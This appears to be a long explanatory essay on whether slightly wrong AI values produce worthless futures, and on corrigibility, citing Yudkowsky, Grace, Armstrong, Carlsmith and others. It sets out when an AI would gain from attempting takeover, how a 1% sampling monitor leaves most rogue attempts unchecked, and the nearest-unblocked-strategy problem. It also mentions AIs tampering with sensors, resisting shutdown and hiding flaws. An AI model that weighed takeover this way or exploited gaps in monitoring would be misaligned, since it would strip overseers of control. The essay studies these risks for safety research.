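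Discounting can reverse the conclusion again. If each year counts for 99% as much as the one before, an event a thousand years from now counts for about 0.004% as much as the same event today. Designers who discount at this rate would lose almost nothing if nobody ever reached another galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill list a wrong discount rate among the mistakes that could eliminate most of the future's value.

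In the discussion thread, Moorhouse says that a future scoring 0.0001 would still be wildly better than the world today, with real happiness and freedom. Another participant accepts that near-best futures are a narrow target but doubts that society should aim for it. The participant argues that society will probably miss, so it might do better to look for reliable improvements on its present state. Moorhouse replies that the most valuable gamble isn't always the right one to take, and he hopes that both approaches lead to similar actions, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power.

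## Whether slightly wrong values lead to worthless outcomes

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, one bad factor can remove most of a future's value. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar claim about the goals of powerful AI systems in an earlier essay, *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it come from human values, reliably and in detail.

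One of his examples is boredom, the human dislike of doing the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks this one. It finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.

### What the argument assumes

Yudkowsky writes that a full defense of his argument would draw on three quarters of his earlier blog posts. He doesn't number his premises, but the argument seems to depend on at least four.

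One premise is that several human values, though not necessarily all, are each indispensable. Apart from boredom, Yudkowsky mentions contact with reality, without which a mind might enjoy the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. He also mentions consciousness, without which the discoveries might be real but nobody would be there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure that such a mind is possible. Distance in this premise is the number of values missing from a description, so a goal with 99 out of 100 human values counts as very close.

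Behavior may not reveal the missing value either. Suppose a person gets nothing from repeating an experience, while an AI values each repetition as much as the first. The two agree as long as nothing repeats. Once the AI can arrange a million experiences, it picks the best one, worth 1, a million times. The person values the result at 1, although a million different experiences worth 0.9 each would have been worth 900,000.

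The argument also depends on valuable things being rare unless someone who values them works to produce them. If they often appeared as by-products, leaving one out of the goal might do little harm. A commenter on Armstrong's *On the fragility of values* points out that people today produce a lot of carbon dioxide without trying to. Armstrong replies that people mass-produce only a few of all possible molecules. The premise about rarity concerns outcomes, and it applies however similar the two goals are otherwise.

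Another premise is that a mind without a human value won't acquire it by thinking. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily find endless repetition pointless, because human boredom is a product of evolution and most efficient agents would explore only as much as improves their results. Suppose a diner has 10,000 dinners left, and the quality of restaurants ranges evenly from 0 to 1. If she cares only about quality and decides in advance how many restaurants to try, she should try about 140 and then eat at the best one every night. With a million dinners left, she should try about 1,400, so the share of dinners she spends exploring falls from 1.4% to 0.14%. This premise compares human values with those of arbitrary minds, whose values may have nothing in common with ours.

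Finally, the AI has to optimize very hard without anyone being able to stop it. In the boredom example this is true by assumption, since the mind already controls everything within its reach.

If all this is right, a goal unrelated to human values, such as making as many paperclips as possible, leads to a worthless future, and so does a goal that lacks one indispensable value. It doesn't follow that every slightly wrong goal leads to a worthless future. Yudkowsky comes closer to claiming that it does in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. He says that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value that an AI with the mutated definition creates would fall off rapidly.

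### How close is close enough

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that human values span a range. People would probably still differ somewhat after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Grace argues that if an AI's values fall within this range, a future under that AI is no worse in expectation than one under other people. Incentives can keep a wider range of values in check, as they do with most selfish people, though that range probably shrinks as agents become more capable.

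Grace calls the distance between an AI's values and human ones $d$. Since $d$ doesn't have to be zero, the question is whether it is small enough. She thinks training could increase $d$ in two ways. It uses a finite number of examples, so the learned values won't match exactly, and it might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended values, in which case $d$ could be anything. If developers avoid such systems, Grace thinks $d$ could plausibly be very small. People, like AIs, may learn their values largely from examples, and developers could probably make AI training more accurate than human learning.

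But a single number leaves out the direction of the error. People disagree about the ideal room temperature by several degrees, but they all want air without carbon monoxide. A heating system could match the average person's preferred temperature to a tenth of a degree and still have a goal outside the range of human goals, because it ignores carbon monoxide. How much people disagree with each other does not predict the harm from an error that no person makes.

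### Faces without noses

Grace also argues that the boredom example doesn't imply much about small errors, because it removes one component of human values entirely. The example's reasoning would also make human faces fragile, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. Yet image generators that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Grace thinks a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009. She also can't think of a slight error that would survive a lot of training and still be a disaster. An AI that values satisfaction a little too much relative to joy doesn't seem to be an example.

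But trained systems do sometimes leave out a whole component. The components at risk are those that never vary separately from the rest in training. The CoinRun agent, for example, left out the coin, which never moved during training. An AI has plenty of chances to learn about noses and boredom, because photographs show noses from every angle and human writing is full of complaints about boredom.

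Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that some small errors are harmless. Let $U(s)$ be the true value of outcome $s$ and $U'(s)$ its value by the learned goal, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $s^*$ is truly the best outcome and $s'$ is the one the AI picks, then

$$U(s') \ge U'(s') - \varepsilon \ge U'(s^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(s^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

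so the AI loses at most $2\varepsilon$, however hard it optimizes.

They worry about a different kind of error, where the learned goal is almost perfect in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few others. Their example is an AI that tampers with sensors so that everything looks fine to people, who then give the same ratings as if everything were fine. Differences between people seem mostly harmless to them by comparison, because everybody would presumably object to the tampering if they knew about it. In this example, Grace's $d$ is small if it stands for the average error and large if it stands for the largest error.

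### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

A more direct reply to the comparison with faces is that an image generator produces typical faces, while an AI that pursues a goal looks for the option with the highest score. Critics therefore compare the AI with a search for the image that a face-recognizing network scores highest, and that image usually doesn't look like a face at all. Jenner and Treutlein add that imitating existing examples isn't enough for superhuman performance, because there are no examples of it.

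One commenter answered by setting a face generator's random inputs to zero, their most probable value, and got a normal face. But this is close to asking for the most typical face, so it doesn't address the problem of high scores.

Another commenter suggests that an AI could plan in the way that some image generators work. These combine a model of which pictures are realistic with a score for how well a picture fits the request. In a simple version, the probability of producing picture $x$ is proportional to

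$$p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is its probability without guidance, $s(x)$ is its score and $\beta$ is the strength of the guidance. An AI could likewise combine a model of realistic futures with a score for how good they are.

Moderate guidance can protect against a flaw in the score even when slightly stronger guidance would produce the flawed result almost every time. Suppose all real faces get the same score, but one picture in a trillion is a meaningless pattern that scores 10 points higher. With guidance strength $\beta = 1$, the pattern turns up about once in 45 million pictures, and with $\beta = 2$ about once in 2,000. With $\beta = 3$, it makes up 91% of them.

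Moderate guidance also keeps the results close to the model's training data. A critic of the proposal predicts that a generator never trained on faces would produce nightmarish ones when guided toward faces. He thinks most good futures would look strange to us today too, so a planner that stays close to the familiar couldn't reach them. The success of image generators is therefore better evidence about AIs that do familiar things than about AIs that search for the best possible future.

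### Omitted values and misweighted values

In Armstrong's model, the true goal $U$ is the minimum of 100 components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, so a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another. A second goal, $V$, is the same except that it omits autonomy.

Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of resources, and each component equals the number of units it receives. The best plan by $U$ gives every component 10 units. An AI that maximizes $V$ gives about 10.1 units to each of the other 99 components and none to autonomy. This plan is 1% better than the first by $V$, but it is worth nothing by the true goal, $U$. Armstrong concludes that values are fragile in their definition. The two goals have similar descriptions but assign very different numbers to outcomes.

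Armstrong argues, however, that values are robust once somebody has defined them correctly. Suppose the AI has the right $U$ but also cares about something irrelevant, $W$, which is always between 0 and 1. If it maximizes $W + U$, it never loses more than 1 of $U$, because gaining at most 1 of $W$ wouldn't make up for a larger loss. For instance, suppose $W$ rises by 0.02 for each unit spent on paperclips, up to its limit of 1. Taking a unit away from the 100 components lowers $U$ by 0.01, so the AI spends 50 units on paperclips and then stops, which lowers $U$ only from 10 to 9.5.

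Without the limit on $W$, each further unit spent on paperclips would raise $W$ by 0.02 and lower $U$ by 0.01, so the AI would spend all 1,000 units on them. Even with the limit, the mixture can fail if $U$ has too little weight. Suppose $W$ rises by only 0.001 per unit and reaches 1 when everything is paperclips. With $U$ at full weight, the loss from each unit would exceed the gain, so the AI would make no paperclips. If training gave $U$ a twentieth of its proper weight, taking a unit from the components would subtract only 0.0005, less than the 0.001 gained, and the AI would again turn everything into paperclips.

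The mixture doesn't help with mistakes in $U$ either. If the AI measures autonomy by how free people say they feel, it may satisfy its version of $U$ perfectly while people have no autonomy.

One commenter objects to using a minimum, because an AI with this goal would refuse to improve almost every component a thousandfold if doing so lowered one of them by 0.001%. An alternative is to add up the square roots of the components, which gives each one diminishing returns but lets plenty of one compensate for a lack of another. The table shows how much of the achievable value the AI loses when it allocates its 1,000 units according to a slightly wrong goal. In the last column, the AI gives half of the components 10% too much weight and the other half 10% too little. For the minimum, this means it misjudges by 10% how many units each component needs.

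| How the components combine | One component missing | All components misweighted by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 100% | 10% |
| Sum of square roots | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Yudkowsky's examples only work if at least some human values combine like a minimum, so that the least satisfied value determines the total. Small errors in weighting don't cause a disaster in either row, which supports Grace's distinction between deleting a component and changing it slightly.

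### Fragile to which changes

In an earlier post, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Grace questioned the claim that human values are complex and fragile. A review of that post argues that people in the debate were often answering different questions. Fragility is how much worse the outcome gets, by human standards, after a particular change to the starting conditions, so it depends on what changes and what happens afterwards. Someone who expects a single AI to gain control quickly and maximize a slightly wrong goal may call value fragile, while someone who expects many AIs with the same goal to improve slowly under human supervision may disagree.

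The review also states a step that Yudkowsky's essay leaves implicit. If nothing with human values shapes the future, nobody optimizes it for those values, but it might still turn out decent by accident. One can conclude that it will be almost worthless by adding that a decent world takes resources and that agents with most other goals would use those resources for something else.

In the discussion of the review, a participant argues that the debate should specify the distance under which human values are supposed to be fragile. He sketches a model that looks only at outcomes near the best one. In simplified form, the loss is approximately

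$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i \delta_i^2$$

where $\delta_i$ is how far the outcome moves in direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is how much people care about that direction. A move of 10 where $\lambda$ is 0.001 costs 0.05, while a move of 1 where $\lambda$ is 100 costs 50. The larger move does a thousandth of the damage. The approximation fails far from the best outcome, which is where strong optimization of a wrong goal may lead.

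A commenter on Armstrong's essay attributes the fragility to how people try to give an AI its values. Someone who memorizes a 12-digit phone number before writing it down will probably get it wrong. Writing each digit as it comes is safer, especially if the writer can ask for corrections. Similarly, an AI that follows instructions could let people correct its mistakes as they appear.

### How hard the AI has to optimize

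Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines fragility as the claim that if two value systems differ slightly, a future optimized intensely for one will have little value by the other. He separates this claim about value systems from the claim that agents with slightly different psychologies will end up with different values after reflection. Either claim could be true without the other. He guesses that the claim about reflection is false, and that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values.

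The definition has exceptions. An agent that wants at least one paperclip is happy with a universe full of paperclips, but an agent that wants as many as possible is unhappy with a universe with only one. People who care mainly about preventing suffering might not mind a universe of paperclips or rocks. Fragility therefore depends on which two value systems are compared, and it can hold in only one direction.

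Even mild optimization for paperclips produces little that people want, but that goal is more than slightly different from human values. Carlsmith suggests considering instead an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. In most situations, it would act much like an AI with the right concepts. He thinks Goodhart effects would make the outcomes of such similar goals diverge only under somewhat extreme optimization, but considers it an open question how much optimization that would take.

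Powerful AIs might not optimize that hard. Carlsmith points out that the standard picture of a paperclip maximizer includes several extra assumptions, for example that it always wants more resources and cares equally about the distant future. Grace describes a system made of a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could reliably tidy a house without looking for strange new ways to do so. Jenner and Treutlein reply that any system that reliably does a task too difficult for all of humanity to do today has to find new ways to do it, almost by definition.

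Many people also feel that fragility matters less if no single AI is in charge. Carlsmith hasn't found a strong argument for this view. If separate AIs fill the universe with paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, the result is no better for people than paperclips alone. One commenter compares people in such a world to an entirely selfish person today. Almost nobody shares that person's goals, but laws and norms still leave them some resources and freedom. The comparison is encouraging only if powerful AIs would keep similar norms toward people.

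### Fragility between people

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why the Goodhart argument for fragility would apply only to AIs. As he states it, the argument sets no minimum difference in values, so it could also apply to two people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree on a great deal today, but with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse futures that Yudkowsky uses as examples of worthless ones, such as endless repetition of the best experiences.

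AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* presents differences in human values as a danger in their own right, because AI may give some people far more power than anyone has now. A utilitarian and a Christian might both work to reduce poverty today. With enough power, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient producers of pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might see the other's future as a radical loss. AI Impacts also gives the counterargument that people might largely agree after extensive reflection.

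The answer affects how reassuring it is for an AI to be inside Grace's region. If values are fragile between people, such an AI may be no worse than a random person with unlimited power, but that could still be terrible. If they aren't, some differences in values are harmless even under extreme optimization, and anyone who fears slightly misaligned AIs has to explain why the AIs' differences would be worse.

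Carlsmith thinks many people would create futures far better than one full of paperclips. Experience can't confirm this, because nobody has had the power to optimize the whole future. People with different values live together partly because laws, incentives and other people's power limit what each of them can do.

A commenter on the essay objects to a broader conclusion some readers might draw, that adding powerful beings with different values always makes things worse for those already here. Ordinary population growth also adds such beings, and the commenter doubts that it makes things worse. He concedes that AIs could be different if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

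### Reasons to seize control

*Value is Fragile* concerns what happens once an AI's goals determine the future. Whether an AI would try to take over is a separate question, and Carlsmith argues that the answer may depend on how much the AI would like a future under human control. In a simplified version of his framework, let $T$ be the value that the AI places on a successful takeover, $F$ on a failed one and $N$ on the best peaceful alternative. If it has no objection to the means, it gains from trying when

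$$pT + (1-p)F > N$$

where $p$ is its chance of success. With $T = 1$ and $F = 0$, the condition is simply $p > N$.

If takeover is very easy, fragility makes little difference to whether an AI has reason to attempt it. An AI with a 99.9% chance of success gains from trying even if a future under human control would give it 99% of what it wants. The same reasoning can apply to an AI with admirable goals, unless it objects to takeover itself.

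When takeover is difficult, fragility can determine whether an attempt is worthwhile for an AI. Suppose people would optimize the future for values slightly different from the AI's, and the AI would see that future as almost worthless. If $N$ is 0.05, a 10% chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. If the AI would instead be fairly happy with the human future and $N$ is 0.8, it needs a chance above 80%. The relevant outcome is the future people would bring about, judged by the AI's goal. Fragility can hold in only one direction, so an AI might be content with a human future even if people would hate the AI's.

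People can therefore reduce an AI's incentive to take over without making its goal more like their own. Carlsmith suggests credible commitments to share power with AIs and to give some weight to what they want. This would work best with an AI that can get most of what it wants from few resources, because an AI that always wants more would still lose a great deal by settling for a small share.

### Which distance each argument needs

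| Argument | Distance it relies on | Premise that still lacks support |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's missing values | Components absent from the goal | Training would leave out an indispensable one |
| Grace's small $d$ | Error on cases like those in training | The error stays small wherever a strong search leads |
| Armstrong's mixture, and the bound of $2\varepsilon$ | Largest error over all outcomes | Developers can keep this error small |
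| AI Impacts' variance between people | Difference between people's values under much greater power | The difference would survive reflection |
| Carlsmith's incentive to take over | Value of a human future by the AI's goal | The AI would want much more than a human future offers |

Researchers can test whether training leaves whole components out of an AI's goal, as they did with the coin, but the goals in those tests are much simpler than human values. Better measurements of the average error won't reveal the largest error. No experiment on an AI can show whether losing one human value would make a future worthless, because that is an ethical question.

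## Goals that tolerate error

The fragility of human values matters most if developers build an AI whose goals will determine the whole future. Yudkowsky calls such a system a *sovereign* AI. People would have to trust it to optimize as hard as it can without accepting correction, so an error in its goal would be permanent. He contrasts this with a *corrigible* AI, which doesn't kill people or take over even though its goals don't exactly match theirs. Many writers use "corrigible" more narrowly, for an AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals.

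In a November 2025 essay, Carlsmith argues that developers should aim for something like corrigible AIs, and that these can be safe even if their motives are quite alien. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. As he reconstructs the book's main argument, training gives an AI a messy set of strange drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behavior, but the world that would best satisfy those drives is worthless to people, and a superintelligent AI could bring it about. Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals leads to a nearly worthless world. But he thinks an AI can be safe without having long-term goals that anyone would want optimized to that extreme.

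### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Carlsmith wants AIs to follow instructions and to reject what he calls rogue behavior, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Such an AI would judge an action by what kind of action it is, and not only by its results. For example, a woman with a strict rule against lying won't tell a lie today even if it would spare her five lies next week. Similarly, the AI would check whether the action it is considering complies with its instructions. If it instead tried to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime, it would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it couldn't follow any once it was off.

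This AI only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, meaning situations in which it really could go rogue. Even then, it can ignore its instructions as long as it does nothing catastrophic. For example, if it gets a chance to copy itself to an outside server and writes a poem instead, it has failed at its task but done no harm.

A sovereign AI has much less room for error, because it looks for the best future it can reach and its goal has to evaluate that particular future correctly. Carlsmith adds that even a sovereign AI with perfect values would probably take control, since it could do more good than quarreling humans. A goal can therefore lead to almost the same outcome as the intended goal and still leave people without a say.

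Companies will want some AIs to pursue goals over years, and power helps with almost any such goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one of an AI's many drives will probably be impossible to satisfy fully, so the AI will always want more. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI a reason to take over, but not necessarily a sufficient one. Unless takeover has almost no downside for the AI, its aversion to the methods required or to failure may outweigh that reason.

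### Cats and adversarial examples

Carlsmith compares a corrigible AI with an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures. Tiny changes to a photograph, which a person might not notice, can make a classifier mistake a cat for something else. These altered pictures, called adversarial examples, suggest that the classifier doesn't recognize cats the way people do. It can still label unfamiliar photographs reliably enough for everyday use.

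Carlsmith suspects that learning to pick an option that complies with instructions is not very different from learning to pick a picture with a cat in it. This assumes the training data are accurate and the AI isn't deliberately misleading its trainers. He says he is no expert on the evidence about classifiers, and that an AI that might destroy the world has to meet a far higher standard.

He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The mismatch makes the AI harder to predict, but it doesn't mean the AI will lie when it matters. Two honest people may disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical counts as lying, and their friends can still trust them both.

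Carlsmith thinks producing the most catlike picture possible takes a more accurate concept of a cat than recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph does. An honest person rules out dishonest options and then chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest sentence anyone could say.

The comparison with classifiers is convincing as long as nothing is searching for the filter's mistakes. Adversarial examples rarely appear among ordinary photographs, but people who look for them find them easily. An AI that pursues a difficult goal within a set of rules may be looking for similar mistakes in the rules, because the most effective plan available can be a harmful one that the rules wrongly permit.

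### The nearest unblocked strategy

If a rule forbids the best plan for reaching a goal, a capable agent may choose the most similar plan the rule allows, which may be just as harmful. AI researchers call this the *nearest unblocked strategy*. In a mild case from Roth and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2 was told not to read certain files and reasoned that it might still be allowed to run them.

Suppose an AI's rule recognizes 99% of harmful plans, and its mistakes are independent. If only five harmful plans would help the AI reach its goal, there is a 95% chance that the rule forbids all of them. If 1,000 would help, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. The rule's average accuracy is therefore almost irrelevant when the AI searches thoroughly enough to find the plans the rule misses.

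Carlsmith considers this one of the two biggest problems for corrigibility. He points out that it doesn't depend on alien motives, since an AI with an ideal human conscience and many possible routes to power might still find one that its conscience allows. Part of his answer is to limit the AI's options through security and monitoring, which in the example means keeping the number of harmful plans closer to five than to 1,000.

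The other big problem is how much weight the rules should have. An AI that gives them too little weight breaks them when the stakes are high, but one that gives them absolute priority may care about nothing else. Almost any sentence has a tiny chance of being false, so an AI that puts avoiding lies above everything might never speak. Carlsmith therefore prefers rules with a large but finite weight, though developers would have to get that weight roughly right.

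He also sees a possible advantage in having the AI pursue its goal only because it was instructed to. If a business AI wants profit for its own sake and is restrained only by obedience, a flaw in its obedience leaves the desire for profit unrestrained. If it seeks profit only because someone told it to, the same flaw may also weaken its pursuit of profit, which makes it less useful but not necessarily dangerous.

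A reader of Carlsmith's essay doubts that ordinary training would produce the safer arrangement. He expects training on hard tasks to direct most of the AI's planning at results, with the rules constraining that planning from the outside. The AI would then see an order to stop as an obstacle to finishing the task.

### A slightly wrong concept of obedience

If a slightly wrong concept of value can ruin the future, a slightly wrong concept of obedience might too. Carlsmith calls this idea the fragility of corrigibility and says he hasn't seen anyone argue for it properly. The most "schmonest" action, meaning the best one according to a slightly wrong concept of honesty, may differ a lot from the most honest one, but neither has to involve taking over the world. An AI with a slightly wrong long-term goal is more dangerous, because seizing power would help it reach almost any such goal.

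Small errors can also matter without a takeover. Carlsmith gives the example of manipulation in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. A highly capable AI might know that a person will answer yes to one phrasing of a question and no to another. It can't just ask her which phrasing is manipulative, because it has to phrase that question too. Some cases may also be too complicated to explain to anyone. If the AI's concept of manipulation is slightly off, it might faithfully obey instructions that it manipulated people into giving. Carlsmith thinks systematic manipulation of this kind could be an existential catastrophe.

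Yudkowsky has argued that people couldn't even build an AI that maximizes paperclips as they understand them, because it would drift toward borderline objects that it counts as paperclips and people don't. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand the optimization that a particular AI applies to it, not unlimited optimization. This is a lower standard, but the manipulation example suggests that it rises as AIs become more persuasive.

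### An exchange about imperfect alignment

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current AIs are imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned, and that even a powerful AI with the wrong goals could be safe to have around if it disliked risk. Bensinger (2025) defended the book in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

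Bensinger writes that imperfect alignment is a problem because AIs keep finding new and better options, not because of the imperfection itself. A goal that leads to good behavior today also has to do so in situations that nobody anticipated. He compares a gradually improving AI to a general who receives one new soldier a day. The slow pace doesn't prevent a coup, and tests on the general while he is too weak to stage one reveal little about what he will do once he is strong enough. Even if his rulers could read his mind and train him to stop thinking about coups, the training would get its first real test only once a coup was possible, when failure could no longer be undone.

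Carlsmith agrees that safe behavior has to carry over to dangerous situations on the first try, and that this could be very hard. But he doubts that the dangerous situations always have to differ much from the safe ones. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no way to go rogue, then test it thoroughly before giving it more access. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work, so that the unmonitored cases look just like the monitored ones. This sampling would help with an AI whose good behavior might not extend to new situations. It would help less with one that is waiting for an opportunity to go rogue, because if developers check 1% of cases, any single attempt has a 99% chance of going unchecked.

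An AI's attitude to risk can determine whether it cooperates or attempts a takeover. Suppose an AI values resources by their square root, so that 100 units are worth 10 to it and 30 units are worth about 5.5. People offer it a guaranteed 30 units for cooperating, while a takeover would bring 100 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a 50% chance of success, the takeover is worth 5 to the AI, so it accepts the offer. An AI that didn't mind risk would attempt the takeover, because its average gain of 50 units is more than 30.

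Bensinger objects that leaving people in charge is also risky for the AI, because they might build a less cautious rival. If the AI believes it has only an 80% chance of receiving its 30 units, the offer is worth about 4.4 and the takeover becomes the better choice. He also thinks AIs are very unlikely to value keeping promises for its own sake, so a deal would stop binding them once they could safely break it.

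Bensinger had written that present safety work is insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill's answer focused on the confidence of the book's defenders. He asked how anyone could be so sure that the work will be insufficient, even with help from AIs of roughly human ability and extra time gained by controlling AIs or making deals with them. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1% to 10%, depending on the definition, and favors many measures at once, including ways to slow development. He also rejected Bensinger's suggestion that he wanted to race ahead. By then, Bensinger had acknowledged being overconfident in his reading of the review.

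The two sides disagree less about near misses than the older debate suggests. Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the book doesn't press the old argument about an AI that has all but one or two human values. Yudkowsky thinks current methods are too crude to get that close. He expects an AI's goal to fit roughly in training, but he expects the outcomes that score highest on that goal to be quite different from what its designers hoped for. If he is right, an AI with long-term goals of its own would be dangerous even if people could live with small errors in its values.

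### Choosing at random among the best options

Developers can also reduce the damage from a wrong goal by limiting how hard the AI optimizes. A *quantilizer*, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in the mid-2010s, does this by choosing at random among good options instead of taking the best one. It starts from a base distribution $\gamma$, which gives each option a probability, for example the probability that a competent person would choose it. The quantilizer ranks the options by score, keeps the top share $q$ of the probability and draws one option from that part. The probability of choosing option $a$ is

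$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top share } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So if $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that option $a$ causes,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

This holds even if nobody knows which options are harmful or why the score is wrong.

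Proxy B shows the effect. It scores every option correctly except for traps, which make up one in 10,000 options and score 10 despite having a true value of −5. The table compares it with proxy A, which is noisy but has no traps, and assumes a very large pool of options, all equally likely in the base distribution.

| Top share $q$ | Chance of picking a trap under B | Expected true value, proxy B | Expected true value, proxy A |
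|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (a random option) | 0.01% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.01% | 100% | −5.0 | 3.6 |

With 100,000 options, an AI that takes the highest score under proxy B almost certainly picks a trap. A quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ draws from the top 1,000, of which about ten are traps, so it usually picks a very good option. Adding more options doesn't change this as long as traps don't become more common.

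The developers have to choose $q$ without knowing how common the traps are. With $q = 0.1\%$, the quantilizer still does well under B, but with $q = 0.01\%$ it picks only traps. Caution also gives worse results when the proxy is harmless. Under A, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ gets 2.4, while taking the highest-scoring of 100,000 options would yield 3.9.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If each trap destroyed a city, even a random choice would be reckless, and a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ would be 100 times as dangerous. Small risks add up over repeated choices. With a 1% chance of a trap each time, an AI that makes 100 independent choices has a 63% chance of picking at least one trap.

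The bound limits success as well as harm. If a person would find a working plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ finds one at most once in 10,000 attempts. It can make good human performance more reliable, but it is a poor tool for problems that people have almost no chance of solving. Companies that want AIs to solve such problems will be tempted to make $q$ smaller.

### Whether a nearly corrigible AI repairs itself

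Developers can correct the AI's goal over time instead of limiting the search. A sovereign AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to protect that goal, because changing it would lead to less of what the AI wants. Christiano has suggested that an AI that mostly wants to keep people in control would instead help them make it more corrigible, because it would also want them to find out where it falls short. He describes this as a broad basin, like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom from any nearby starting point.

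If he is right, developers only need to give the AI a goal inside the basin, not the exact goal they intended, and conceptual closeness would then lead to closeness in outcome. The reader who criticized Carlsmith thinks the best way to do this is to give the AI the single goal of empowering the person in charge. The AI would follow instructions and accept correction because of that goal, so it wouldn't need rules that conflict with it. He isn't sure this would work reliably and notes that training might instead produce an AI that seeks reward. Such an AI would start outside the basin and have a reason to hide any flaw that earns it reward.

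Self-repair may also miss the flaws that matter most, which are those that distort an AI's idea of what counts as a flaw. For example, an AI that equates empowering people with making them rich might point out every error in its accounts but see nothing wrong with that definition. Suppose an AI has 100 flaws and willingly reports 95 of them, but fails to report the other five because they distort its judgment in this way. If the developers fix half of the remaining reported flaws in each round, about three of the 95 will be left after five rounds, along with all five unreported flaws.

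Another proposal is to make the AI uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to listen to them. Carlsmith points out that this also gives it a reason to resolve the uncertainty in ways people would object to, such as scanning their brains. Once it is sure of the answer, it no longer has this reason to accept correction, even if the answer is wrong.

Carlsmith also takes seriously the worry that corrigibility is unnatural for an advanced mind. Intelligent agents may strongly tend to pursue their own ends rather than accept shutdown or changes to their goals. In that case, even a small departure from corrigibility would grow. He sees this worry as mostly a restatement of the argument that power helps with almost any goal, so its strength depends on whether the AI has long-term goals of its own.

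Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superhuman AIs with alien motives, and he doesn't want people to do so for long. He hopes that AIs of intermediate ability will follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025 did and help find a safer way to build their successors. Bensinger, summarizing a conversation with a colleague, expects almost no progress from this plan if companies keep racing. He argues that an AI that isn't smart enough to notice that its preferences conflict with people's probably isn't smart enough to do the research either. He is assuming that both take about the same intelligence, which nobody has shown.
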